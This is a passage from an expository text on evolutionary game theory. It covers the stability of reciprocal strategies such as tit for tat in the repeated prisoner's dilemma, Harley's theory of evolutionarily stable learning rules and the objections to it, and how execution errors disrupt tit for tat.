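The prescribed move is strictly better in every row. A player at fault who refuses punishment saves 1 now but must still accept it before cooperation can resume. A wronged player can defect without harming later cooperation, so cooperating would only forgo the extra payoff. The first two comparisons require w to exceed c/b, and the third holds for any w. Mistakes must also be rare, and both players must agree about who did what.

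Boyd's result shows that reciprocity can be stable, but not that evolution will lead to it. ALLD is stable under the same conditions. According to Boerlijst and colleagues, so is Grim, Nash's unforgiving strategy. A population that plays Grim ends up defecting after the first mistake in each game. Stability may also be weak in practice. If each player errs once in a thousand moves, a situation that requires two particular mistakes in a row arises about once in a million chances, so selection has little effect on how players respond to it.

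Simulations by Boerlijst and colleagues suggest that some of these stable strategies are easier to displace than others. The simulations used extremely long games, a 0.1% error rate and mutants that each entered at 0.11% of the population. When the temptation payoff was high, populations of ALLD and Grim did not last long, while populations of contrite tit for tat did. An ESS resists only invasions that are small enough, and in a very long game even a tiny group of cooperators can earn enough from one another to do better than defectors.

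### How large an invasion can a strategy resist?

Both before and after Boyd's paper on mistakes, researchers also looked for weaker definitions of stability that a strategy could meet when players make no mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* sets out four conditions on payoffs. Under all four, a common strategy A resists any mutant B that does worse against A than A does. The conditions differ in what they require when B does as well against A as A does.

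| Condition | Requirement when B ties against A | Does TFT meet it if w > c/b? |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's collective stability | None | Yes |
| Bendor and Swistak's condition | A does at least as well against B as B does | Yes |
| Maynard Smith's ESS | A does better against B than B does | No, because of ALLC |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum's condition | A does at least as well as B against every third strategy | No, because of suspicious TFT |

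García and van Veelen call a strategy neutrally stable if it does at least as well as any rare mutant, which corresponds to the second row. TFT qualifies because a mutant can score as well against TFT as TFT does against itself only by cooperating in every round. TFT then gets 20 against the mutant, the most any strategy can average against itself. But infinitely many strategies are neutrally stable, including some that never cooperate, so neutral stability doesn't favor reciprocity in particular.

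Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, therefore asked how common a strategy must be before selection can no longer reduce its share, whatever the invaders do. The lower this threshold, the larger the invasion the strategy can withstand. In the donation game with w = 0.9, TFT can resist ALLD with any share of the population above 1/18, while ALLD needs more than 17/18 (94%) just to resist TFT.

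Some invaders are harder for TFT to resist. Consider one that defects in the first round, cooperates from then on with anyone who also opened with a defection, and defects for ever against everyone else. These invaders earn 18 with each other and 3 against TFT, while TFT earns 20 with itself and −1 against them. If the share of TFT is p, it does better when

20p − (1 − p) > 3p + 18(1 − p), or p > 19/36.

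TFT needs about 53% of the population to survive this invasion, which is still much less than ALLD needs to hold off TFT. Bendor and Swistak proved more generally that, under a standard evolutionary dynamic, retaliatory strategies that cooperate conditionally need the smallest share to stabilize. The less a strategy earns when everyone plays it, the larger the share it needs, and pure defection is the least robust. The result also covers many other games that pose problems of cooperation.

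Bendor and Swistak concluded that part of Axelrod's evolutionary argument was false but that his main intuition was right in this sense. Their result is probably the best defence of the claim that evolution favours reciprocity, because they compared strategies with each other instead of asking whether each one is perfectly stable. However, the result covers only selection, and drift can still reduce a strategy's share when a neutral mutant is present.

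### Invasion by way of a neutral mutant

García and van Veelen call it an "indirect invasion" when a neutral mutant drifts into a population and gives an advantage to a second mutant that could not have invaded alone. In their example, TFT is replaced by ALLC and then ALLD. The second mutant has to gain from the first, so selection keeps it in the population, whereas in Boyd and Lorberbaum's pair the second mutant helps the first to spread and need not do well itself.

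Indirect invasions can also move a population out of defection. Suspicious tit for tat ties with ALLD when nobody makes mistakes, because neither ever cooperates first. A third strategy, which cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner's last move, loses 1.9 in total against ALLD when w = 0.9. Against suspicious tit for tat it loses 1 in the first round, but both players cooperate from the second round on, and it scores 17 in total. It can spread once drift has carried suspicious tit for tat to just over 10% of the population. For comparison, ALLC has to reach 63% of a TFT population before defectors can begin to spread.

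García and van Veelen (*In and out of equilibrium I*, 2016) proved that if w is large enough, there is a path of this kind out of every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They put no limit on how complicated a strategy may be, so even a more sophisticated strategy cannot block all of these paths. They do assume that players make no mistakes.

To see whether populations would follow such paths, García and van Veelen simulated strategies as machines with any number of internal states. A mutation could add or delete a state, change the move made in a state, or change which state came next. They used the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, added 1 to each payoff, and set w to 0.75. Populations of 512 and 1,024 moved back and forth between cooperation and defection. According to van Veelen and García, simulated populations spend most of their time in one equilibrium or another but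 regularly leave through indirect invasions. The average level of cooperation thus depends on how long each equilibrium lasts, which depends on which mutations occur and how often. García and van Veelen consider this more important than how clever the strategies are.

Even a very small penalty for being able to retaliate changes the result. Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, subtracted a small amount from each strategy's payoff for every internal state. TFT needs two states, one for cooperating and one for retaliating, while ALLC needs only one. Two TFT players never use the retaliation state, so ALLC earns slightly more among them and spreads by selection instead of drift. A strategy can avoid this problem by using all of its states in ordinary play. Schlag's "Tat for Tit", for example, defects in the first round against a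 copy of itself and then cooperates for ever. But it has a "toothless look-a-like", a mutant with the same number of states that behaves identically among Tat for Tit players but does not punish later defections. The mutant earns the same payoff, so it can drift in, and a third strategy can then exploit it. ALLD is the only equilibrium strategy without a toothless look-a-like, and the only pure strategy that is stable by itself.

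Van Veelen and Garcia also found that ALLD is the only ESS when each extra state in a strategy lowers its payoff. Any other neutrally stable strategy must begin by defecting, as Tat for Tit does. ALLD does not last forever in their simulations either. When the reduction in payoff per state is very small, mutants that would be neutral without it are almost neutral, and they can still become common enough through drift for the population to move away from defection.

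André doubts that evolution can reach most of these equilibria. Under his alternative criterion, a population can move to a new strategy only if, against the common type, that strategy does strictly better than the common type itself and better than every mutant that requires a smaller change. The criterion deliberately excludes neutral drift and the meetings among rare reciprocators on which Axelrod and Hamilton relied, so under it a population of ALLD players in a prisoner's dilemma can never become reciprocal. André concludes that reciprocity must have evolved where individuals already had some immediate interest in cooperating, and so not from a prisoner's dilemma. However, drift in a small population, or meetings among reciprocators where relatives often meet, may be strong enough to make the excluded transitions possible.

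## Harley's theory of evolutionarily stable learning rules

The stability results above assume that an individual inherits or copies a whole strategy. A player of tit for tat responds to its partner's moves, but it never switches to another strategy that would do better. Many animals do change their behaviour according to its results. A bird that finds little food in one place starts to look elsewhere, and its genes don't need to specify which place is best. In 1981 the biologist Calvin Harley asked which way of learning selection would favour in such animals.

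Harley's *Learning the Evolutionarily Stable Strategy* treats the learning rule as the inherited trait. A learning rule is a procedure that turns an individual's past payoffs into its chances of choosing each action. Two birds with the same rule may behave differently because they have received different payoffs. Dridi and Lehmann (2014), in *On learning dynamics underlying the evolution of learning rules*, distinguish two timescales in such a theory. Within a lifetime, an animal's rule and its experience produce a sequence of actions. Over generations, selection changes how common each rule is.

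### Why surviving rules should lead to an ESS

A learning rule is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, no rare mutant rule can spread. The definition is the same as for an ESS, except that the competitors are rules and the payoffs are what their users collect over a lifetime. Harley argued in four steps that any such rule must lead its users to an ESS of whatever game they are playing.

1. Animals inherit learning rules, so selection acts on the rules and affects actions only through them.
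2. Learning takes up a small part of an animal's life, so a rule's success depends on the behaviour that its users finally settle on.
3. If the users of the common rule settle on something other than an ESS, a mutant rule that does lead to an ESS earns more and spreads.
4. A rule that survives this competition must therefore take its users to the ESS.

In a single-encounter prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, players whose common learning rule leads them to cooperate half the time average 2.25 per encounter with each other. A mutant that learns to defect every time averages 3 against them, so its rule spreads. Learning therefore gives cooperation no advantage that it lacked when strategies were inherited. If Harley is right, learners end up defecting in this game, just as a population evolving under the replicator dynamics does.

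The rest of the argument depends on an assumption in the second step. O'Connor (2017) points out in *Evolving to Generalize* that Harley and Maynard Smith ignored what animals earn while they are still learning, an omission that critics later attacked. Suppose one rule takes 50 rounds to find the ESS, and its users earn 2 per round until then and 3 per round afterwards. Users of a second rule settle at once on an inferior behaviour that earns 2.5 per round. Over 1,000 rounds, users of the first rule earn 2,950 and users of the second earn 2,500. Over 80 rounds, the second rule does better, with 200 against 190. The two break even at 100 rounds, so Harley's argument requires animals to live long compared with the time they take to learn.

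Learning must also benefit animals in some way, because in a constant environment they could inherit the ESS and save the time and brain tissue that learning requires. As O'Connor explains, biologists usually answer that learning is useful where conditions vary. An animal that inherits the right behaviour for one set of payoffs does badly when the payoffs change, while a learner can adapt.

### The relative payoff sum rule

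No particular rule follows from the argument so far. Harley proposed the relative payoff sum (RPS) rule as an approximation to what selection should produce. An animal using it keeps a running total of payoffs for each action and chooses each action with a probability equal to its share of the combined total.

O'Connor describes a closely related rule with an urn. The urn starts with one ball of a different colour for each action. The animal draws a ball, performs the action of that colour, puts the ball back and adds more of the same colour in proportion to the payoff, so successful actions become more likely. In Harley's rule, older payoffs also count for less, and each action's total tends to return to a fixed level, called its residual.

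Let S be an action's current total, r its residual and m the memory factor, which is the share of the old total that carries over to the next round. After each round,

new S = mS + (1 − m)r + payoff,

where the payoff is zero for any action the animal did not choose. Payoffs must not be negative, since a negative total would make no sense as a share. A payoff received n rounds ago counts for mⁿ of its original value. The residual represents an inherited tendency to perform the action, so actions with different residuals start with different probabilities.

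Take two actions, A and B, with residuals of 1 and a memory factor of 0.9. Both totals start at 1, so the animal is equally likely to choose either action. Suppose it chooses A in the first round and gets a payoff of 2. The new totals are

- for A, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 2 = 3
- for B, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1

The chance of choosing A has risen from 1/2 to 3/4. What happens next depends on the second round.

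| Second round | Total for A | Total for B | Chance of choosing A in round three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays 2 | 4.8 | 1 | 83% |
| B pays 2 | 2.8 | 3 | 48% |
| Either action pays nothing | 2.8 | 1 | 74% |

When each action has paid 2 once, the animal is slightly more likely to choose B, because B paid more recently. A's total falls by the same amount whether the animal chooses A and gets nothing or doesn't choose A. If a long run without rewards follows the first payoff from A, the chance of choosing A falls from 75% to 63% after ten rounds and continues to fall towards one half.

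The animal doesn't have to know the rules of the game, who its opponents are, or what it would have earned from the other action. Dridi and Lehmann show that the RPS rule without residuals belongs to a large family of learning rules that differ in how much an animal remembers, how strongly it prefers the action with the highest value, and whether it also updates the values of actions it did not choose. In fictitious play, for example, a player works out what every action would have earned against its opponent's latest move. Dridi and Lehmann also include tit for tat in this family, as a rule that remembers only the last round.

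According to *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations* (Perepelitsa, 2019), Harley got the idea for the RPS rule from biochemical processes in neural circuits. The rule is also a version of the law of effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike formulated in the 1890s: animals tend to repeat actions that have brought good results and avoid those that have brought bad ones.

### Matching and equal payoffs

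Harley expected evolutionarily stable learning rules to share several properties with the RPS rule. Recent payoffs should count more than old ones, because conditions change. An animal should never entirely give up an action, because it would then never find out that the action had become worthwhile. In the example above, if A always yields 2 and B yields nothing, the chance of choosing A levels off at about 95%, so the animal keeps trying B occasionally. Inherited biases should influence early choices and matter less as experience accumulates.

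The remaining property is matching, in which an animal divides its choices among options in proportion to the total return it gets from each. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported matching in 1961 in pigeons that pecked at two keys for food. Matching follows almost directly from the RPS rule. If the residuals are small, an action's total is roughly the sum of its recent payoffs. The animal chooses actions in proportion to these totals, so its choices match its returns.

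An animal is matching when each option's share of its choices equals that option's share of its food. Suppose a pigeon gets 30 grains from 75 pecks at one key and 10 grains from 25 pecks at another. It makes three-quarters of its pecks at the first key and gets three-quarters of its food there, so it is matching, and it gets 0.4 grains per peck at both keys. Now suppose one lever always gives 2 units of food per press and another always gives 1. An animal that pressed the first lever two-thirds of the time would get four-fifths of its food there, so it would not be matching. Under the RPS rule, its preference for the first lever would then grow, which would raise that lever's share of the food further. With fixed payoffs like these, choices match returns only when the animal always uses the same lever. A lasting division of choices requires returns that fall as the animal uses an option more.

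These equal returns connect matching to the ESS. When an ESS is a mixture of actions, every action in it must earn the same on average, as Hawk and Dove do in the earlier example. Otherwise, individuals could gain by using the better action more often. A learner that keeps using two actions and matches its choices to its returns also equalizes their payoffs. If everyone in the population does this, no one can gain by shifting towards either action.

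Competition for food provides a simple example. In 1979 the biologist Manfred Milinski studied six sticklebacks in a tank, with food arriving at both ends but faster at one. Suppose 12 items a minute arrive at one end and 6 at the other. With four fish at the first end and two at the second, each fish gets 3 items a minute. If one fish moves from the slower end to the faster, it shares 12 items with four others and gets only 2.4, so it does better to stay. When the food arrived in a ratio of two to one, Milinski's fish divided themselves roughly four to two. Harley simulated foragers of this kind, as well as single animals choosing between two food sources, and found that the RPS rule brought them close to the ESS.

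These simulations support the claim that the RPS rule can find an ESS. They are weaker evidence that the rule is itself evolutionarily stable, which would require it to resist invasion by every other learning rule. Matching in real animals is also indirect evidence, since other learning rules may produce it.

### How Maynard Smith used the theory

Maynard Smith adopted Harley's theory in *Learning the ESS*, a chapter of his 1982 book *Evolution and the Theory of Games*. The chapter begins with an experiment by Baldwin and Meese, who put two pigs in a box with a lever at one end and a food dispenser at the other. When a pair settled into a stable routine, the dominant pig pressed the lever and rushed to the dispenser, where the subordinate pig was waiting.

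Each pig's behaviour is stable given what the other does. The dominant pig is rewarded for pressing the lever as long as enough food is left when it arrives, and the subordinate is rewarded for waiting. The opposite arrangement would be hard to learn, because the dominant pig, waiting at the food, could keep the subordinate away and leave it little reason to press again. Richard Dawkins had called such a result a developmentally stable strategy. Unlike an ESS, it is maintained by rewards during the animals' lives rather than by differences in reproduction.

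Harley's theory adds a reason to expect the two kinds of stability to coincide. This was valuable to Maynard Smith because biologists who observe an animal's behaviour often don't know how much of it is learned. If selection favours only rules that lead to an ESS, they can predict the same behaviour whether or not it is learned. O'Connor notes that theorists have used the analysis of learning to argue that ESS behaviour should occur in the real world.

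Maynard Smith presented the theory again in his 1984 article *Game Theory and the Evolution of Behaviour*, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with commentaries by other researchers, including one by Selten and Hammerstein.

### What the rule does in a large population

Simulations cover one set of payoffs at a time. Perepelitsa derived an equation for Harley's rule that covers all symmetric games with two actions and positive payoffs. Members of a large population meet at random in pairs, play once and update their totals. The equation describes how the share of the population with each possible pair of totals changes. It is an approximation that works best when the population is large and each payoff is small compared with the totals. Because partners change after every round, the results apply to single encounters and not to reciprocity.

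If everyone has the same totals, the equation reduces to a version of the replicator dynamics. With x as the chance of choosing the first action,

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (payoff of the first − payoff of the second)/(sum of the two totals).

Learning then moves behaviour in the same direction as selection would, as Harley's theory requires, but with a different denominator, the sum of the animal's payoff totals. If animals remember every payoff equally, this sum keeps growing and each new payoff has less effect. After 100 payoffs of 2, starting from two totals of 1, the sum is 202, and another payoff of 2 changes a probability by at most one percentage point. With a memory factor of 0.9 and residuals of 1, the sum never exceeds 22 if payoffs are at most 2, so the animal can keep learning quickly.

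When one action is always better, as defection is in the prisoner's dilemma, a population eventually learns to use it all the time if memory is perfect or the residuals are zero. With fading memory and positive residuals, everyone ends up choosing it most of the time but not always. For Axelrod's payoffs, residuals of 1 and a memory factor of 0.9, the equation gives a final chance of defecting of about 92%, so Harley's rule leads close to the ESS but does not reach it.

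In games like Hawk–Dove, where the ESS is a mixture, a population of learners with perfect memory can reach the ESS even though its members play different mixtures. Adding 2 to every payoff in the earlier example makes them all positive without changing the ESS. The population's average chance of playing Hawk then approaches one half, but individuals can remain different, with some playing Hawk 80% of the time and others 20%. Once the average is one half, Hawk and Dove have the same average payoff, so learning no longer shifts anyone's behaviour in either direction. With fading memory and positive residuals, by contrast, everyone moves towards the same mixture.

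Other games have two ESSs. Suppose two players get 3 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and 1 each if they choose differently. A population with perfect memory learns to choose A if the average chance of choosing A starts above one-third, and B if it starts below. The rule leads to an ESS in either case, but it may be the one with the lower payoff for everyone.

Perepelitsa also simulated 100 learners in a game with one better action. The time until at least 90 of them chose it at least 90% of the time was roughly inversely proportional to the rate of forgetting. From this Perepelitsa concluded that selection should favour small residuals and fast forgetting, but that conclusion applies to a game whose payoffs stay the same. Groß and colleagues (2008) studied choices whose rewards change at random and note that an animal must then keep sampling the alternatives. Without a residual,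 the total for an unused action fades towards zero, and the animal may never discover that the action has begun to bring rewards.

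## Objections to Harley's theory

At least six commentaries on Maynard Smith's 1984 article cited Harley's paper, and Maynard Smith cited it again in a response in the same issue. The title of Selten and Hammerstein's commentary refers to "gaps in Harley's argument". Such gaps do not necessarily make the conclusion false, since the argument may still hold for many animals and many games. The most detailed objections to the theory of learning come from other authors and concern different steps of Harley's argument.

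### Fixed behaviour as a competitor

Harley's first step treats learning rules as the only competitors, although a mutant might instead inherit a single action and avoid the cost of learning. Varying conditions can make that cost worth paying, but this leaves open what kind of variation is enough. An animal's partners differ from one another, and the mixture of behaviours in a population changes over time, so social life might supply the variation by itself. Smead and Zollman (2009), in *The Stability of Strategic Plasticity*, tested this idea. ("Plasticity" is a biologist's term for the ability to change one's behaviour in response to circumstances.)

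In their model, individuals play a game many times with each partner. Some always perform the same action, and others learn. A learner discovers the best reply to a partner that never changes its action, while two learners settle on a Nash equilibrium, each with an equal chance of ending up in either role. As in Harley's argument, the game lasts long enough that mistakes made during learning don't matter. But the ability to learn reduces every learner's payoff by a small amount k.

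Smead and Zollman proved that a population of learners is never an ESS in a game with two actions. The proof assumes that each action has only one best reply. M is the higher of the two payoffs that the actions earn against their respective best replies. The proof has four steps.

1. A mutant that always performs the action with the higher figure earns M among learners, because they all learn the best reply to it.
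2. If two learners settle on an equilibrium in which each keeps to one action, each faces the best reply to its own action, so neither earns more than M.
3. If they settle on an equilibrium in which both mix their actions, they earn less than M. Some of their encounters match an equilibrium of the first kind, which pays at most M. In the rest, either player would have done better by switching, and even then would have earned at most M.
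4. Learners therefore average at most M − k with each other, while the mutant earns M, so the mutant spreads.

Learners can still persist in a mixed population. Smead and Zollman's payoffs for the Hawk–Dove game are each 1 higher than those given earlier, which does not change the ESS. With k = 0.1, the averages are as follows.

| Type | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against a learner |
|---|---|---|---|
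| Hawk | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Dove | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Learner | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

In a population of half Hawks and half Doves, everyone averages 1.5. A learner plays Dove against Hawks and Hawk against Doves and averages 1.9, so learners spread. However, every learner backs down from a Hawk. Once Doves are gone and Hawks make up a share h of the population, Hawks average 3(1 − h) and learners average 1.9 − h. These are equal when h is 0.55, so the population settles at 55% Hawks and 45% learners. Everyone then averages 1.35, less than before learning appeared. A Dove would average only 1, so Doves cannot return.

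Learners disappear in the prisoner's dilemma because they learn to defect, and an individual that inherits defection does the same without losing k. Learners also disappear in games where the players do best by choosing the same action. An action that is the best reply to itself always earns more against itself than a learner earns against it, so even a small increase in its numbers gives it an advantage over any seemingly stable mixture that includes learners.

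Learning may nevertheless spread for a time before it disappears. In a population where 90% always cooperate, 5% always defect and 5% learn, Axelrod's payoffs give cooperators an average of 2.7, learners 4.5 and defectors 4.6. Learners increase at first because they exploit cooperators, but as cooperators become scarce, they lose out to defectors. Biologists call this sequence, in which inherited behaviour replaces similar learned behaviour, the Simpson–Baldwin effect. In Smead and Zollman's calculations, learning increased at first from most starting points in all three kinds of game.

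The proof has exceptions in larger games. In rock–paper–scissors, two learners who mix their moves equally lose only k, the payoff deducted for learning, while a mutant that always plays the same move loses every round to them. A mutant that plays each move a third of the time can still invade, because it earns 0 and doesn't lose k. In a variant where paper earns 2 against rock instead of 1, a population of learners can resist every mutant, but only if a learner whose moves all earn the same chooses the one that hurts its opponent most. Smead and Zollman regard this as a bizarre way to learn.

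Smead and Zollman also considered that a learner still trying out actions may harm its partner more than itself. In a population of learners, individuals with inherited behaviour could then do worse than learners, and learning could be stable. To test this, they removed the fixed fitness penalty for learning and had learners make the wrong move in a small share of rounds. Among games with two actions, learners were an ESS in only one narrow class, at least when everyone else used a single action.

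In one such game, two players who choose A get 2 each, and two who choose B get 1 each. If they choose differently, the player who chose B gets 1.95 and the other gets nothing. Suppose that learners try to choose A but choose B by mistake in 10% of rounds. They then average 1.806 with each other, while a mutant that always chooses A averages 1.8 with them. A learner's mistake loses it only 0.05 when its partner chooses A, and earns it 1 instead of nothing when its partner also chooses B by mistake. A mutant that always chooses B averages only 1.095, because learners respond to it by choosing B. The learners' advantage in this game is tiny, and it depends on their making mistakes often enough.

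Smead and Zollman concluded that variation from outside the population, such as a change in the payoffs, must explain why learning evolved. Suppose, for example, that the better of two actions changes every 100 rounds, that the worse one yields 1 less per round, and that learning reduces the payoff by 0.1 per round. An inherited action is the worse one half the time, so it loses 0.5 per round on average. A learner that keeps performing the old action for n rounds after each change loses an average of n/100 + 0.1 per round, so it does better than an inherited action only if n is below 40.

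### What animals earn while they learn

Harley's second step is harder to defend if learning evolved because the environment keeps changing. O'Connor argues that animals in a changing environment may spend much of their lives learning, so earlier analyses were wrong to leave out the payoffs animals receive while they learn.

O'Connor tests the point with learning generalization, in which an animal that has learned how to respond to one stimulus responds in the same way to similar ones. Researchers have observed it in mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and insects. Generalization is puzzling under Harley's theory because it prevents an animal from learning the best response to every stimulus.

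The reason is clearest with only two stimuli. Each has a correct response with a payoff of 2 and an incorrect one with a payoff of 1. A learner has a separate urn for each stimulus and adds balls for successful responses, as described earlier. If it does not generalize, it eventually learns both correct responses and averages 2. If it also adds a tenth as many balls of the same colour to the other urn, it ends up choosing the correct response about five times in six, no matter how long it practises, and averages about 1.83. If it adds equal numbers to both urns, it can't learn to treat the two stimuli differently, and it averages 1.5, as it would by choosing at random.

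But generalization also speeds up learning, because an animal that responds to one stimulus also learns about others it has rarely or never met. O'Connor simulated learners facing between 100 and 500 stimuli, arranged along a line, for 1,000 to a million rounds. Each stimulus had its own best response, which also did fairly well for its neighbours. Learners that generalized most widely did best in short simulations with many stimuli, while those that did not generalize did best in the longest simulations with the fewest stimuli.

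O'Connor then let five rules compete under the replicator dynamics. One rule did not generalize, and the other four generalized over increasingly wide ranges. The animals faced 100 stimuli, and every 1,000 rounds they had to start again with new ones, so each stimulus came up only about ten times before the change. The rule with the second-narrowest range of generalization took over the population. Generalization also evolved under many settings when the simulated animals had to unlearn their old responses after each change.

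These simulations may understate the benefits of generalizing, because each stimulus had a different best response. A bird foraging for blackberries sees fruit of many sizes and colours but has only two responses, to eat or not to eat. Generalizing then causes mistakes only for berries on the boundary between edible and inedible.

This is a clear counterexample to Harley's claim that every stable learning rule leads to an ESS, but a limited one, because the game has only one player. An animal's payoff doesn't depend on what others do, so the ESS is just the best response to each stimulus. The long simulations are also consistent with Harley's theory, since precise learners win when they have enough time. The disagreement is therefore about how much of their lives animals spend learning, which differs between species and tasks.

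### When the same partners meet again

Harley's third step, that a mutant rule leading to an ESS displaces a rule that leads elsewhere, held in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example. But that example assumes that partners keep changing, so the mutant's behaviour has almost no effect on what the others learn.

The result can be the opposite if the same two learners stay together. Suppose they have settled on cooperation and will play 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. If both keep cooperating, each earns 3,000. A mutant that switches to defection earns 5 per round until its partner learns to defect too, and then 1 per round. If the partner takes 50 rounds to respond, the mutant earns only 1,200 in total. The mutant gains only if its partner takes more than 500 rounds, or half the game, to respond. Defection is the ESS of a single round, but here a rule that leads to defection does worse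 than one that maintains cooperation.

A defender of Harley could reply that the relevant game is the whole series of rounds, in which a player chooses between strategies such as tit for tat and ALLD. But this makes the third step harder to apply. The repeated prisoner's dilemma has no ESS if players make no mistakes, so no learning rule can lead to one. If they do, both ALLD and contrite tit for tat can be stable, and Harley's argument doesn't determine which an animal should learn. Learning would also take much longer, because an animal would have to play each strategy for many rounds before comparing their payoffs.

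### Matching and the relative payoff sum rule

Harley supported the relative payoff sum (RPS) rule with simulations rather than a proof, although mathematicians had already proved that some other rules converge. Selten and Hammerstein cited two 1951 papers on one such rule, fictitious play. George Brown proposed the rule in one paper, and Julia Robinson proved in the other that it solves two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

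Alasdair Houston published comments on Harley's paper in 1983 and returned to the RPS rule with Sumida in 1987. Dridi and Lehmann list these among the few early studies of evolutionarily stable learning rules. In another, *Properties of Evolutionarily Stable Learning Rules*, Tracy and Seaman (1995) noted that Harley had not proved that stable rules converge. They proved that both stable rules and the RPS rule lead to matching with probability one. This supports Harley's claim about the outcome of learning, but it does not prove that the RPS rule can resist every other rule, because two rules that both lead to matching may yield different payoffs along the way.

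Matching can also give an animal less food than it could get. Suppose an animal makes a share x of its visits to food source A, which yields 4 − 4x per visit because the food there has less time to recover when the animal visits often. Source B always yields 1. Under the RPS rule without residuals, the animal shifts towards A as long as A yields more per visit than B. It ends up making three-quarters of its visits to A, where both sources yield 1, so it averages 1 per visit, the same as if it visited only B. If it made only three-eighths of its visits to A, it would get 2.5 per visit there and average 1.56 overall.

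If a large population shares the two sources, one animal's visits have almost no effect on the yield, and matching leads to the ESS as before. The RPS rule is therefore much better suited to competition in a large group than to an animal that depletes its own food supply. In the latter case, a mutant that allowed for the effect of its own visits would do better.

Real animals don't always make the best use of their options either. In 1981 the psychologist James Mazur reported that optimization theory failed to predict how pigeons chose between two responses, and Maynard Smith cited this result in the 1984 article. Animals may match their choices to their returns even when another pattern would give them more food. If so, observations of matching are evidence about how animals learn, but not evidence that their learning rule is the best one available.

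Hines and Bishop (1983), in *On learning and the evolutionarily stable strategy*, studied what happens when individuals acquire their strategies inexactly, so that offspring may not behave just as their parents did. They proved that learning can increase the variety of strategies in a population and leave its average behaviour well away from the ESS, which means that individual learning errors don't necessarily cancel out.

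### Searching for rules that resist invasion

Even if no proof identifies a stable learning rule, simulations can let several rules compete. In 2009, Hamblin and Giraldeau compared three learning rules using a genetic algorithm, a program in which successful variants leave more copies and mutation produces new ones. The rules competed in the producer–scrounger game, in which producers search for food and scroungers eat what producers find. Scroungers do well when they are rare and badly when there are few producers to exploit. According to Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *A model for the evolution of reinforcement learning in fluctuating games*, Hamblin and Giraldeau showed that the RPS rule can be the evolutionarily stable one in this game. This supports Harley's rule more directly than the original simulations did, because the rule had to compete with alternatives.

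Other searches gave different results. Arbilly and colleagues found that simple and complex learning rules can coexist in the producer–scrounger game. Josephson compared rules that give different weights to the payoffs an animal would have received from actions it did not choose. Rules that gave these payoffs more weight were stable most of the time. This counts against the RPS rule, which ignores them.

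Dridi and Lehmann therefore asked when it helps to learn from untried actions. In their model, each animal inherits one of two learning rules and produces offspring in proportion to its average payoff. A trial-and-error learner updates only the value it assigns to the action it has just performed. A hypothetical learner also updates the value of the other action, using a correct calculation of what that action would have earned against the partner's latest move. During the animals' lives, the game changes at random between versions of the prisoner's dilemma, Hawk–Dove and a coordination game. The model includes no fitness penalty for either learner's abilities.

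Each action has a "motivation", which depends on the payoffs credited to it. If M(C) and M(D) are the motivations for cooperating and defecting, the chance of cooperating is

e^(λM(C)) / (e^(λM(C)) + e^(λM(D))),

where λ determines how strongly the animal favours the action with the higher motivation. When λ is zero, it chooses at random.

The extra information can make players less likely to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In an example with λ = 1 and Axelrod's payoffs, two players start with all their motivations at zero and both cooperate in the first round. The model halves the first payoff of 3, so each player's motivation for cooperating rises to 1.5 under either rule. A trial-and-error learner's motivation for defecting stays at zero, so it cooperates in the next round with a probability of 82%. A hypothetical learner also credits defection with half of the 5 it could have earned,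 which raises its motivation for defecting to 2.5 and reduces its chance of cooperating to 27%.

A hypothetical learner keeps moving towards defection as it gains experience, because defecting would have paid more whatever its partner did. Two trial-and-error learners, by contrast, can keep rewarding each other for cooperating. If one of them meets a partner that always defects, it earns nothing by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it learns to defect too.

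Dridi and Lehmann found that trial-and-error learning outcompetes hypothetical learning especially when animals interact repeatedly with the same partner in cooperative games. If partners change at random every round, selection tends to favour hypothetical learners, though trial-and-error learners sometimes persist at a low frequency. The best learning rule therefore depends on both the payoffs and how long partnerships last. In a lasting partnership, a rule that uses more information can do worse even when the information is free and accurate.

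### Where Harley's claim still holds

Harley was right to treat learning rules as products of selection, and some of the theory's predictions survive these objections. The predictions are most plausible for animals that compete in large groups, such as Milinski's sticklebacks. In a large group, each individual has little effect on what the others learn, so it gains by shifting towards whichever action has the higher payoff. Conditions must also change often enough for learning to be a net advantage, but slowly enough for animals to complete most of their learning. In such cases, biologists can reasonably expect learned behaviour to be close to an ESS, though generalization and occasional sampling of inferior actions may prevent it from reaching one exactly.

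The broader claim, that every evolutionarily stable learning rule must lead to an ESS, is false. It is also of little use for understanding reciprocity, because in lasting partnerships a rule that leads to the ESS of a single round can lose to one that maintains cooperation. To predict what such partners will learn, biologists need to know how quickly each responds to the other and what information each uses.

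## How errors damage tit for tat, and how forgiveness repairs it

In most of the calculations so far, players do exactly what their strategies prescribe and see exactly what their partners do. Real partners make mistakes, which theorists call noise. There are two kinds. An execution error is a move the player did not intend, as when an animal carrying food to its partner drops it on the way. A perception error is a failure to see correctly what the partner did, as when the food arrives but the partner receiving it doesn't notice. Boyd showed that execution errors can make some strategies formally stable, but they do great damage to tit for tat (TFT).

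### One mistake, then another

Suppose two TFT players have cooperated for four rounds, and in the fifth the second player defects by mistake.

| Round | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Cooperates | Defects by mistake |
| 6 | Defects | Cooperates |
| 7 | Cooperates | Defects |
| 8 | Defects | Cooperates |

When one of two tit for tat players defects by mistake, each copies the other's last move, so they take turns defecting until one makes another mistake. With Axelrod's payoffs, they average 2.5 per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, they average 1 instead of 2.

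Sigmund (1998) points out in *The Social Life of Automata* that another mistake may help or make things worse. In round eight, the first player is due to defect and the second to cooperate. If the first player cooperates by mistake, both cooperate from round nine on. If the second player defects by mistake, both defect from round nine on. Only a further mistake can end the mutual defection, and even then the players go back to taking turns defecting.

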